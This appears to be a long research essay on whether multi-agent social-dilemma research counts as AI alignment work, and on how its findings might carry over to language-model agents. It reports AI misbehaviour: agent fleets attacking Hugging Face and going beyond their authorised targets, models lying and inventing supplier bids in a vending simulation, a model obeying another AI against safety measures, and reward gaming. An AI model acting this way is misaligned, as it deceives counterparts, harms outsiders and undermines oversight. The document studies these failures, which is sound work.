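The manifesto's aim was greater capability. It ends by advising intelligence researchers to pay more attention to multi-agent dynamics, and it does not discuss dangers from AI. Yet it reviews one theory that should worry a safety researcher. In this theory, human intelligence grew because people had to manipulate others in their group to gain status, and each increase in cunning made further cunning necessary. Training AI on that principle would reward the manipulation that alignment researchers fear, and would produce the opposite of the behaviourist genie, which is safe because it does not model minds.

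Leibo and his co-authors weren't certain the idea would work. They thought that autocurricula might not produce enough variety and that humans had escaped repetitive cycles largely because culture preserves what earlier generations learned.

### A field that its founders kept apart from alignment

The manifesto came out in March 2019. Dafoe and colleagues date the first draft of their agenda for cooperative AI to that August, and three of the manifesto's four authors helped write the agenda. These researchers therefore don't divide neatly into those who wanted more intelligent agents and those who wanted more cooperative ones.

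The cooperative AI agenda argues for a precise definition of its field, which might otherwise acquire an "amorphous cloud of meaning" that took in aligned AI, trustworthy AI and beneficial AI. It distinguishes cooperation from alignment by the number of principals. Alignment deals with "vertical" problems, in which a human has priority over a machine. Cooperative AI deals mainly with "horizontal" problems, in which several principals have preferences that all count. If alignment succeeds, the human and the machine want the same thing, so their relationship is an unusually easy case of cooperation. Researchers turn to methods of controlling the machine if alignment fails, but these are not a main concern of cooperative AI either.

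Dafoe and colleagues did claim a social purpose. They noted that people who want AI to be beneficial often recommend research on safety, fairness, interpretability and robustness, and proposed adding cooperation to the list. They preferred the name "Cooperative AI" to "multi-agent AI" or "game theory" because those names leave out the purpose of the research. They treated cooperation as another way to make AI beneficial, alongside safety, so anyone who calls the research alignment work is making a claim that its founders deliberately avoided.

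In 2022, DeepMind's Game Theory & Multi-Agent team described its own work in *Developing, Evaluating and Scaling Learning Agents in Multi-Agent Environments* (Gemp, Anthony and colleagues). The overview covers eight areas, starting with the computation of equilibria, combinations of strategies in which no player can do better by changing only their own strategy. Cooperative AI appears in the last area, "MA for Good", together with a study of how learning agents come to discriminate against each other. The team says that problems of cooperation are a key part of its motivation, but they take up a small part of the overview. The overview may underrepresent research on social dilemmas, because Leibo and Graepel are not among its 27 authors, though Hughes and Lanctot are.

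Several of the team's projects were plainly about capability. In one, agents learned to imitate an expert they had just watched, which the team saw as a step towards "more generally intelligent artificial agents". Another project recast a standard calculation in data analysis as a game, which makes the work easier to divide.

Two other projects came closer than Gathering to alignment in the narrow sense, because they involved people. One of them, Fictitious Co-Play, trains an agent with varied artificial partners so that it can work with strangers. The agent performed well with human partners in Overcooked, a cooperative cooking game, without training on human data. Gemp and colleagues call this a promising step towards agents that can assist people in unfamiliar situations.

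The other project, HCMD-zero, learns rules for sharing resources in an investment game where players are tempted to let others do the investing. Copies of the system compete in elections, and it learns from participants' choices which rules people prefer. People consistently preferred its rules to the alternatives. This is a way of learning what people want when the principal is a group. It also resembles computational social choice, which Critch rated far above multi-agent reinforcement learning. The overview doesn't present either project as alignment research, but judging by their content, both fit that label better than the better-known experiments with apples.

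### Critch's forecast about fleets of agents

In 2020, Critch scored his ten research areas for helpfulness to existential safety, educational value and neglect. The neglect scores include a forecast for 2030. The table shows five of the areas, with scores out of 10.

| Area | Helpfulness | Educational value | Neglect in 2015 | Neglect in 2020 | Neglect in 2030 (forecast) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
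| Preference learning | 1 | 4 | 5 | 1 | 0 |
| Multi-agent reinforcement learning | 2 | 6 | 5 | 4 | 0 |
| Computational social choice | 7 | 7 | 7 | 5 | 4 |
| Interpretability | 8 | 6 | 8 | 6 | 2 |
| Accountability | 8 | 3 | 8 | 7 | 5 |

He gave multi-agent reinforcement learning only a 2 because he thought companies would mostly use it to deploy fleets of machines. He expected the area to keep growing because it gives learning algorithms a source of ever harder tasks. The manifesto makes the same argument, but he worried about where it would lead. He doubted the field would become more civic-minded unless arguments like his changed how its researchers thought.

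Companies now run fleets of agents. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that about 30,000 agents were running at once on one of its internal platforms. OpenAI had tens of thousands working on the hacking test that led to the attack on Hugging Face, which is a fair example of a fleet harming a bystander. Critch was right about what companies would do, but that doesn't show that research on multi-agent reinforcement learning helped them do it. These fleets run on language models, which get much of their ability from training on text, and companies may have built them without any help from Gathering or its successors.

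The low score of 2 is also a weak reason for classing the research as capability work, because Critch gave preference learning, a core part of alignment research, a 1. He thought companies would mostly use preference learning to model customers well enough to sell them products and show them advertisements. He objected similarly to alignment research in general, because he expected it to bring powerful systems into use sooner and leave less time to agree on treaties to govern them. A critic who cites the 2 against DeepMind therefore has to accept the 1 as well, or explain why Critch was right about only one of them.

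Critch rated multi-agent reinforcement learning higher for its educational value, because it lets researchers see firsthand how hard it is to get a group of agents to behave well. He expected most existential risk from AI over the coming decades and centuries to come from the complex behaviour of such groups, and from people underestimating it. He thought the field studied an important difficulty but would mostly produce unhelpful tools.

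Critch also argued that technical research is useful for existential safety because it makes regulation easier to impose. Governments hesitate to require something that looks impossible, and companies can exploit this by saying that nobody knows how to comply. That excuse is harder to sustain once researchers have published a partial solution. He thought the most important thing a computer scientist could do was to prepare such solutions 10 to 30 years before the public demanded them.

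By this standard, a test of whether fleets of agents harm outsiders would be valuable, because a regulator could eventually require companies to pass it. Melting Pot made a start on such a test by recording how the background agents fared, although these results didn't count towards the main score.

### Evidence that others built on the research

The manifesto describes an application of its own idea, an algorithm called Malthusian reinforcement learning, from another 2019 paper led by Leibo. When a group of agents succeeds, the algorithm makes it larger. This increases competition for limited resources, so the agents can't rely on their old behaviour for long. According to the manifesto, this drives them out of mediocre strategies in which the best single-agent methods get stuck.

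OpenAI took up the term in the same year. *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (2019) describes agents that learned to use boxes and ramps in a simulated game of hide-and-seek, although they were rewarded only for hiding and finding. It cites the manifesto, the paper on Malthusian reinforcement learning and an earlier DeepMind model of agents sharing a limited resource. This is clear evidence that OpenAI's researchers knew the work and found its vocabulary useful for a paper about capability.

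The evidence that the manifesto made the hide-and-seek agents possible is weaker. Programs had long improved by playing against themselves, and the manifesto's own examples include TD-Gammon, a backgammon program from the 1990s, and AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program. The manifesto gave a name and a general theory to a practice that was already producing impressive results.

The connection to language models is harder to trace. Several academic studies of language models in social dilemmas use DeepMind's games or have Leibo as an author, but they don't explain how companies train the agents they deploy. Srinivasan and colleagues distinguished cooperative AI from their own work on teams of language models, which suggests that the two developed largely apart. Some of these researchers work at Anthropic, but one paper about testing teams can't show how the company trains its agents.

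None of this documents a link between DeepMind's research on social dilemmas and the fleets at Anthropic and OpenAI, so the charge that the research produced those fleets is unproven on the public evidence. A link could still exist, since companies have commercial reasons to keep their training methods private.

Critics of the research cannot easily argue both that it was irrelevant to frontier systems and that it sped them up. If experiments with apples and rivers reveal little about language models, they have probably done little to make those models either safer or more dangerous.

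The two claims are compatible only if the part that carries over is the part that adds capability, which is possible. An agent trained to clean a river can't do anything useful in an office, but the general method of training against many varied partners could work for almost any learner. The manifesto promoted this method. It can also help agents cooperate, as it did for Weis and colleagues, whose agents learned from a wide range of partners how to respond to a new one. The method is so general that whether it makes systems safer or more dangerous depends on what developers reward.

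### Where safety researchers placed the work

Safety researchers had listed multi-agent problems before cooperative AI had a name. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) includes them among the problems of designing a safe AGI. One worry is that an AI could exist as many copies acting at once, and another is that it could create helpers that keep working after people shut down the original. Both are closer to what OpenAI's agents did in July 2026 than to a dispute between loyal agents with rival owners.

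*X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (Hendrycks and Mazeika, 2022) divides safety research into robustness, monitoring, alignment and systemic safety. Alignment covers only work to make the AI system itself less hazardous, for example by making it honest or less inclined to seek power. The paper puts cooperative AI under systemic safety, which deals with the conditions around the system and also includes using machine learning for computer security and to help political leaders make better decisions.

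Hendrycks and Mazeika also rated twelve research problems from one to three for importance, neglectedness and tractability. They gave cooperative AI the top rating for importance and neglectedness and the bottom rating for tractability. Honesty and power aversion, two of their central alignment problems, got the same ratings for importance and neglectedness. Hendrycks and Mazeika say the ratings are rough estimates, but they show that people can leave a topic out of alignment and still consider it just as important.

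They want cooperative AI agents to have dispositions such as a tendency to help strangers and an interest in others achieving their goals, whereas Dafoe emphasised skill. They also hope that AI systems will cooperate to restrain one that seeks power, but Yudkowsky expects sufficiently intelligent systems to cooperate at humanity's expense. The outcome depends largely on whether the cooperating systems already care about people, so the plan needs ordinary alignment research to succeed first.

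Hendrycks and Mazeika say this research should not bring large gains in general capability along with the gains in cooperation. A higher score on Melting Pot would be poor evidence of meeting this condition, because Tešić and colleagues found that general competence substantially affects the scores.

A count of papers seems to be stronger evidence against calling this research alignment work. In *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024) found 80 safety papers that Anthropic, DeepMind and OpenAI had published between January 2022 and July 2024. They assigned each paper to the category that fitted it best, putting 31 under better ways of using human feedback, 19 under interpretability and none under multi-agent safety.

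The count of zero partly reflects how Delaney and colleagues searched. They checked the companies' websites, then looked for preprints whose first author worked at one of the companies and whose title contained certain safety-related terms. "Melting Pot 2.0" contains no such term, and some other relevant papers had a first author from outside DeepMind. Delaney and colleagues acknowledge that the count understates how much work the companies were doing on multi-agent risks.

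Four papers from the period might be relevant: *Melting Pot 2.0*, the 2023 review of cooperation, a paper on social norms and the team's 2022 overview. If all four had counted as safety research, multi-agent safety would have had 4 papers out of 84, or about 5%. Honest AI had 3 out of 80, or about 4%. Including the four papers therefore changes the result from complete neglect to a small but ordinary share. The count can't settle whether they should be included, because the dispute is about whether such work is safety research.

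Delaney and colleagues also observe that DeepMind's multi-agent team doesn't describe itself in terms of safety or large-scale risks. But they note that senior figures at Anthropic and Google DeepMind sit on the board of the Cooperative AI Foundation, which suggests more interest among leaders than the publications do.

Delaney and colleagues' analysis of incentives is more informative than the count. If one company's system fails, it is clear who is responsible. If the harm comes from several companies' systems interacting, responsibility is unclear, so neither reputation nor regulation gives any single company much reason to prevent it. Companies have a reason to improve cooperation between agents, because it makes the agents more useful to customers, but much less reason to study how that cooperation affects outsiders. Delaney and colleagues didn't expect this to change much and thought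 progress on multi-agent safety might be slow without support from governments, philanthropists or universities.

### Google DeepMind's own boundary

Google DeepMind set out its approach to severe risks in 2025. Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, distinguish four kinds of risk:

- Misuse, in which a user deliberately gets an AI to cause harm
- Misalignment, in which an AI knowingly causes harm against its developer's intent
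- Mistakes, in which an AI causes harm without realising it
- Structural risks, in which harm comes from the interaction of several people, organisations or AI systems

The paper deals with misuse and misalignment. In a footnote, Shah and colleagues say that most harms from failures of "multi-multi alignment" would be structural risks. This is the kind of alignment that Critch and Krueger worried about, involving many people and many AI systems. Shah and colleagues leave structural risks out of scope because each may need its own remedy and many require new norms or institutions that an AI developer can't easily create. The paper's 30 authors include Dafoe and Shane Legg, but not Leibo, Hughes or Graepel.

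A company may consider a risk important even if one of its papers leaves it out. Shah and colleagues argue that alignment research can help indirectly with structural risks, which they call a much bigger category than mistakes. If developers can train a model to meet whatever standard they choose, governments have more freedom in what they require.

Their definition also usefully separates structural harms from other multi-agent problems. A harm is structural if nobody could have prevented it simply by changing one person's behaviour or one system's alignment or safety controls. The example of the two fishing companies fits well, since making either agent more loyal would leave the lake just as empty.

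In DeepMind's terms, the attack on Hugging Face was mainly a case of misalignment, even though hundreds of agents took part. Most of them were copies of a single model, and a better-aligned model would probably have prevented the attack. AI overseers that agreed to deceive their developer would also be mainly a case of misalignment.

The harm from pricing software at German petrol stations is hard to classify. In the smallest markets, margins rose only where every station had adopted the software, so a single owner could perhaps have kept prices down by not using it. If so, the harm wasn't strictly structural, but software that earns more for its owner is hardly misaligned either. Shah and colleagues say that their four kinds of risk overlap and don't cover everything, and they are concerned with far more serious harm than higher petrol prices.

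DeepMind's own classification counts research on collusion against a developer as alignment work, but not research on social dilemmas between loyal agents. The company's best-known multi-agent experiments were almost all about social dilemmas, so the classification would exclude them. It would include research on how copies of a model behave once they can communicate.

Multi-agent research may become more important to ordinary alignment plans. Hammond and colleagues point out that most safety research studies a single system, though more and more proposals for safer AI rely on several systems interacting. DeepMind's approach is one of these. Shah and colleagues expect powerful systems to become too difficult for people to supervise unaided, so they plan to use AI to help oversee AI. That plan depends on whether the overseer can be trusted, which is a multi-agent question.

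### Appropriateness as an alternative to alignment

*A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (2024), a later paper by Leibo and co-authors, proposes replacing alignment with appropriateness as the standard for AI. Behaviour is appropriate if it suits the norms of the situation. A joke that is fine from an assistant for comedy writers may be unacceptable from a customer-service agent, so a single list of human values can't determine the right behaviour.

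Appropriateness has an advantage over intent alignment when an agent's actions affect people other than its user, because it can explain what the agent did wrong even if the agent did what its user wanted. The assistant that books a table at every restaurant in town does exactly what its user wants, so it is aligned in the narrow sense. Most people would still object, because they expect diners not to reserve tables they won't use.

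If appropriateness were the goal, some of DeepMind's earlier experiments would also become more central to safety. An agent that has to behave appropriately must learn norms from how people enforce them, which is close to what agents learned to do in the experiment with poisonous berries. But this would change the standard for classifying the research without adding evidence that its findings hold for language models or human norms.

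The paper by Shah and colleagues suggests two objections to dropping alignment, though appropriateness wasn't its subject. First, an AI might confidently give answers it knows are wrong without its overseers catching the errors. Its conduct would look appropriate to everyone present but would still be dangerous. Second, appropriateness is itself a target, and developers would still need techniques for training a model to meet it. Shah and colleagues describe methods for aligning a model with any chosen target, including a loosely specified one. Appropriateness might therefore replace obedience to a user as the aim of alignment research without making that research unnecessary.

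Norms can also be bad, or merely useless like the second taboo in the berry experiment. Two years before the appropriateness paper, Hendrycks and Mazeika observed that moral attitudes had changed on many issues within a few decades and that people might still be overlooking serious wrongs. They worried that powerful AI could lock in the values of its time. An AI that always followed current norms could lock them in without anyone intending it, unless it also learned how people criticise and revise their norms.

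The paper's acknowledgements suggest that DeepMind's multi-agent and safety researchers had more contact by then than Critch's reading lists implied in 2020. They credit Gillian Hadfield with a critical part in most of the paper's ideas, and they thank Victoria Krakovna and Dafoe, who both later co-wrote the 2025 safety paper. Being thanked for a conversation doesn't mean that Krakovna and Dafoe agreed, and the safety paper still defines misalignment by the developer's intent.

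Some new situations may have no settled norms for an AI to learn. People agree that breaking into another company's computers is wrong, but they have had much less time to decide whether a thousand copies of a model may share notes during a test, or what one copy should do when it sees the others cheating.

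## What would have made the results transfer to frontier systems

A result about which behaviour earns the most reward has a reasonable chance of holding for both small trained agents and language models, a much better chance than a result about how one algorithm learns.

### How the two kinds of agent differ

A Gathering agent and a language-model agent can face identical payoffs and still have little else in common.

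| | DeepMind's small agents | Language-model agents | Findings this puts in doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | No knowledge | Human text, then training as an assistant | Which behaviour is harder to learn, and which appears first |
| Setting | Moves on a grid | Messages, documents and software tools | Particular tactics, and ways of measuring them |
| Goal | A reward fixed by the experimenter | A principal's instructions, on top of the developer's training | Remedies that change the reward |
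| Adaptation | Millions of steps of trial and error | Often a single conversation, with no change to the model's parameters | How quickly groups change, and methods that steer a partner's learning |

The finding about network size depends on what agents know before training, because it relied on shooting being harder to learn than picking apples. A language model has already been trained on text about both cheating and sharing, so there is no reason to expect cheating to be harder for it to learn.

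Leibo and colleagues could measure defection by counting shots, but a language model can also defect by lying about the rules or backing out of a promise. Language models also have an advantage for researchers, because they can read the rules of any game a researcher can describe. Tewolde and colleagues point out that researchers have to build a reinforcement learning agent for each particular arrangement, such as a contract or a mediator, so it is hard to say what "the same" agent would be under a different one.

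Remedies such as guilt and envy depend on the trainer having final control over the agent's goal. A developer could add similar penalties when training a language model, but users give the model instructions after training. In the experiments by Huynh and colleagues, Claude Haiku 4.5 almost stopped giving at zero risk when it was told that only its own cash mattered.

Differences in how agents adapt matter most for methods like Advantage Alignment, which make generosity rewarding for a partner that is still learning. A released model's parameters usually stay fixed, and only its behaviour within a conversation can change. But developers train language models through many rounds of trial and error before release, so findings about long training remain relevant to that stage.

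### Why findings about incentives should carry over better

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, defecting earns 1 + p more than cooperating against a partner that cooperates with probability p. Suppose an agent cooperates with probability x = 1/(1 + e^(−θ)), where θ is a number that training can adjust. A learner that always adjusts θ in the direction of higher reward changes it in proportion to

−(1 + p) x(1 − x).

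The rate of change in cooperation is negative whenever the level of cooperation, x, is between 0 and 1, so cooperation declines from any starting point in that range. The starting point affects only the speed. Since x(1 − x) is 0.25 at x = 0.5 and about 0.0099 at x = 0.99, an agent that starts at 0.99 initially changes about 25 times more slowly than one that starts at 0.5. The argument is the same whether the agent sees a grid or reads text.

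The argument covers only single rounds. Restraint can also be stable in repeated games, so the argument can't fully explain why the models that Piche and colleagues trained became greedy in those games, as earlier small networks had.

The argument also assumes that the agent follows its reward, but a model not trained on the game may not. When Huynh and colleagues paired models with scripted partners that gave fixed amounts, the type of partner explained 69–92% of the variation in what four of the five models gave. Risk explained at most 5%, even including its interactions with partner type, whereas it would have explained half for a perfect player in the same games. A prediction based on incentives can therefore fail for a model in ordinary use and still hold once a developer trains that model to maximize profit.

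Findings about an algorithm depend on many more details. Small agents trained with Advantage Alignment used a separate network to estimate how good their situation was, but such estimates tend to be unstable for language models. Piche and colleagues instead compared games with matching starts, and had each model sometimes play against older versions of itself. They then removed each change in turn, with three training runs per version:

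| Version | Splitting items | Trust-and-Split |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 111.4 | 41.3 |
| No older versions as opponents | 82.7 | 42.1 |
| No comparison of matched games | 108.3 | 27.0 |
| No Advantage Alignment term | 83.5 | 29.0 |

Greedy play earns 82.5 when splitting items and 27.5 in Trust-and-Split, so each game needed a different addition, and neither addition was enough without the original idea. Even the full method failed on Olmo with the settings that had worked for Qwen. So far the idea has transferred to only one family of models, and that took considerable re-engineering.

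### How learning from human comparisons reached language models

Another method that began with small simulated agents went on to shape nearly every chatbot. In 2017 Paul Christiano, Jan Leike, Shane Legg and three others at OpenAI and DeepMind published *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*. A person watched two short clips of a simulated robot or an Atari game and chose the better one. A second network, the reward model, learned to predict these choices. If it gives the clips total scores of a and b, it predicts that the person will prefer the first with probability

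eᵃ/(eᵃ + eᵇ).

With scores of 2 and 1, that is about 73%. The agent then learned by ordinary reinforcement learning, with the predicted score as its reward. About 900 comparisons were enough to teach a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips.

The formula needs only a score for each option, so the options can also be paragraphs. Daniel Ziegler and colleagues at OpenAI used the method on GPT-2, an early language model, in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019). They changed the learning algorithm and had people choose among four pieces of text instead of two clips. They also added a penalty for straying too far from the original model's writing, because GPT-2, unlike the robot, began with knowledge worth keeping. In *Training Language Models to Follow Instructions with Human Feedback* (2022), Long Ouyang and colleagues, also at OpenAI, applied the method to GPT-3. People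 preferred the answers of a model with 1.3 billion parameters trained this way to those of the original GPT-3 with 175 billion.

One weakness also carried over from the 2017 research to Ziegler's summarising model. Both systems learned to look good to a judge, which is what their reward encouraged. In the 2017 research, a simulated gripper learned to place itself between the camera and an object so that it only appeared to be holding the object. The summarising model learned to copy whole sentences, and Ziegler's team suspected that the people judging it relied on simple rules of thumb.

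Three things probably helped the method succeed: it worked with any kind of agent, companies needed it for a product, and its inventors had access to language models. The social dilemma research had the first advantage in part. The penalty for inequality needs only a list of everyone's rewards, and any agent that can play a game can be tested with a held-out partner. But a company's negotiating agent seldom has information about what a deal is worth to the other side, so it often could not calculate the penalty.

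OpenAI had paying users whose instructions GPT-3 often failed to follow, and training on human comparisons of its outputs addressed that problem directly. DeepMind's multi-agent research had no comparable product to serve. It studied problems such as the overuse of shared resources, which a chatbot with one user does not face.

The role of access is harder to judge. Christiano and Leike also co-wrote the 2022 paper, so two of the method's inventors helped turn it into a product. DeepMind was training its own large language models by 2021, but its best-known papers on social dilemmas up to 2022 used small networks trained from scratch. Its publications don't show whether the obstacle was access, cost or a lack of interest.

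The lack of a product was probably the most important gap, because a company with a commercial reason to use a method can pay to adapt it and give its inventors access to the models. But this is only a plausible reading of one success, and other methods may have had all three advantages and still failed.

### A test of whether scarcity makes language models defect

In Gathering, agents fired more often when apples were scarce. Some studies of language models appear to show a similar effect. In *Survival at Any Cost?* (2025), a group whose shared battery ran low soon stopped negotiating and took power from a forbidden grid. *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes* (2026) had seven very small language models compete for a resource of limited capacity. When the resource was scarce, using more varied models or training them by reinforcement learning made overload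 worse.

*Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce* (2026) found that a seller's odds of sending a misleading or otherwise misaligned message were 58% higher when its stock was low. The evidence is weaker than that figure suggests, because the result depended on which AI judge labelled the messages. With either of two replacement judges, the increase was 31–36% and no longer statistically significant. With all three judges combined, it was 10%.

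Other results suggest the opposite. Agents in *TerraLingua* (2026) were more aggressive and territorial when food was abundant, while moderate scarcity encouraged them to coordinate. When *The Energy Society* (2026) halved the number of jobs available to its agents, larger models stayed active for fewer rounds, but small models performed well, and two of them earned more per unit of energy used.

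These studies measured outcomes as different as theft, overload, misleading messages, aggression and earnings, so someone who already had a view could find a study to support it. In a fair test, researchers would choose the prediction and the measure before any language model played.

Here is one possible design, with numbers invented for illustration. Two agents draw water from a tank for four rounds. The tank supplies S units a round, where S is between 7 and 12, and each agent can draw at most 6. If both draw, they share the supply equally. In the first round only, an agent can use its turn to lock the other out of the remaining three. These are the total payoffs, with the row player's first:

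| | Other draws | Other locks |
|---|---|---|
| Draw | 2S, 2S | 6, 18 |
| Lock | 18, 6 | 0, 0 |

When S is 12 or 10, locking loses water whatever the other agent does. When S is below 9, locking out a peaceful partner pays, because 18 is then more than 2S. If the partner draws with probability q, locking is the better choice when

q > 3/(12 − S).

That threshold is 75% at S = 8 and 60% at S = 7, so the incentive to lock grows as water becomes scarcer. The same logic applies in Gathering, where a rival barely reduces an agent's reward if there are more apples than the two can pick.

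The researchers would first train small networks at S = 12, 10, 8 and 7 to check that the networks behave as expected. They would then publish their prediction, prompts, list of models and method of analysis. They might predict that locking is at least 15 percentage points more common at S = 7 than at S = 12. If the true rates were 25% and 10%, about 100 games at each level would be enough to detect the difference roughly four times in five. Huynh and colleagues ran ten games per condition and acknowledge that this limited what they could detect.

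Each language model would see a record of its partner's earlier games. Some partners would be scripts that always draw or always lock, and others would be models that the researchers had not used when writing the prompts. The best reply to a partner that always locks is to draw, however scarce the water is, so a model that locks anyway is not responding to the payoffs. Half the prompts would tell the model to earn as much as possible for its principal, and half would leave the goal unstated. The researchers would also rewrite the story several times, replacing water with computing time or warehouse space, since one story might trigger a familiar response.

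The design also needs a check that the model responds to incentives at all. In a second game, the agent is alone and can either draw S/2 units in each of four rounds, or spend the first round repairing a pump and then draw 6 units in each of the other three. Repairing yields more when S is below 9, as does locking out a peaceful partner, but repairing harms nobody.

| As water becomes scarce, locking | Pump repairs | Conclusion |
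|---|---|---|
| Increases | Increase | The prediction holds for this model |
| Stays rare | Increase | The prediction fails: the model follows incentives but avoids harming its partner |
| Decreases | Increase | The prediction fails, and scarcity has the opposite effect |
| Increases | Do not change | The model reacts to the idea of a shortage, not to the payoffs |
| Does not change | Do not change | The model has fixed habits, so payoffs cannot predict its behaviour |

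The last result would count against the prediction for models in ordinary use, but not for models that a developer trains on such games. A second stage would therefore train an open model at each supply level and repeat the test with new partners. This would be closer to the original experiment, because the Gathering agents also learned from reward. It might also meet a funding condition of the Cooperative AI Foundation, which expects to fund research on the origins of cooperation-relevant abilities only if the research aims at general conclusions about their causes.

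### Getting the findings into training and release tests

Developers publish some multi-agent results, mostly about teamwork. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8, the company's report on the model's abilities and safety, has a multi-agent section under capabilities that covers agents searching the web or writing code together. In a similar comparison for Opus 4.6, Anthropic had reported that a team scored 86.57% on BrowseComp, a web-search test, and the best single agent scored 83.73%. Agents that share a goal can coordinate badly, but such a test can't show whether they would exploit an agent working for someone else. The contents pages of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 list team tests again, and no heading there indicates a test with conflicting interests.

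Public leaderboards rarely test multi-agent behavior. In April 2026, Tewolde and colleagues reviewed the hundreds of benchmarks on three popular leaderboards and found only two that concerned multi-agent settings. One consisted of knowledge questions about finance, and the other was Vending-Bench, a simulation by Andon Labs.

In the current version, Vending-Bench 2, a model starts with $500 and runs a vending-machine business for a simulated year, negotiating with suppliers by email. Anthropic had trained Opus 4.7 in business skills and in resisting hostile agents, then found that this training contributed to dishonesty and left the training out of Opus 4.8. Opus 4.8 did not misbehave in the same way, but scammers fooled it more easily and it negotiated worse deals. The table shows each model's final balance at two effort settings.

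| | Maximum effort | High effort |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7 | $10,937 | $7,971 |
| Opus 4.8 | $2,992 | $5,787 |

The balances alone can't confirm Anthropic's explanation, because the two models differ in other ways. But Anthropic trained a model to deal with other agents, found that the training made it less honest, and changed its approach. It listed the balances under capabilities and discussed the dishonesty in its alignment assessment, so at least one frontier developer already treats a model's conduct towards other agents as an alignment matter.

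Anthropic says it is now working on training that improves a model's business skills while keeping its behaviour ethical. This is an obvious place to try ideas from social dilemma research, such as training against varied partners. Advantage Alignment would not be enough by itself, because it optimises only for payoffs and does not penalise lying.

Vending-Bench ranks models by their final balance, so a model can score well while cheating others, much like the winning entries in the Melting Pot contest. Anthropic's June *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 included the benchmark, but the July card for Opus 5 has no heading for it in its table of contents. Ten days after the July card, TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) reported that Opus 5 had set a record on Vending-Bench while inventing supplier bids, breaking truces and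 ignoring refunds. If the truces were agreements to keep prices high, though, breaking them may have helped customers.

OpenAI added a release test in response to the attack on Hugging Face. According to its launch post, *GPT-6 Astra*, the test measures whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task goes beyond its authorised target. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 48% of cases without its usual safeguards, and Astra in none. This is a large improvement on one cause of the attack, but a very low rate for one agent may still be too high for a large group of agents. If each of 1,200 agents had an independent 0.1% chance of going beyond its target, the chance that at least one would do so would be 1 − 0.999¹²⁰⁰, or about 70%. This calculation leaves out the possibility that the agents that found the message board could influence one another.

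An outside audit of Opus 4.8 gives another reason to test models together. The non-profit Meridian Labs and the UK AI Security Institute looked for attempts to compromise AI safety measures and found one clear case of serious concern, in which the model was following instructions from another AI system. A test with only human instructions would have missed this case, though one case can't show that models behave worse in groups.

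A release test based on the social dilemma research would report what the principal, the other agents and any outsiders each gained or lost, along with any lies the model told. It would also separate what the model can do from what it tends to do, a distinction the Cooperative AI Foundation asks applicants to make. Developers would need to keep some partners and scenarios out of training, or the model might just learn to pass the test. Anthropic says it already keeps the prompts and detailed scenarios in its alignment assessment separate from those it uses in training.

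The developer would also have to decide before testing which results would delay a release. It would have to make the team that trains the model responsible for meeting that standard, because that team can change the training that led to a failure.
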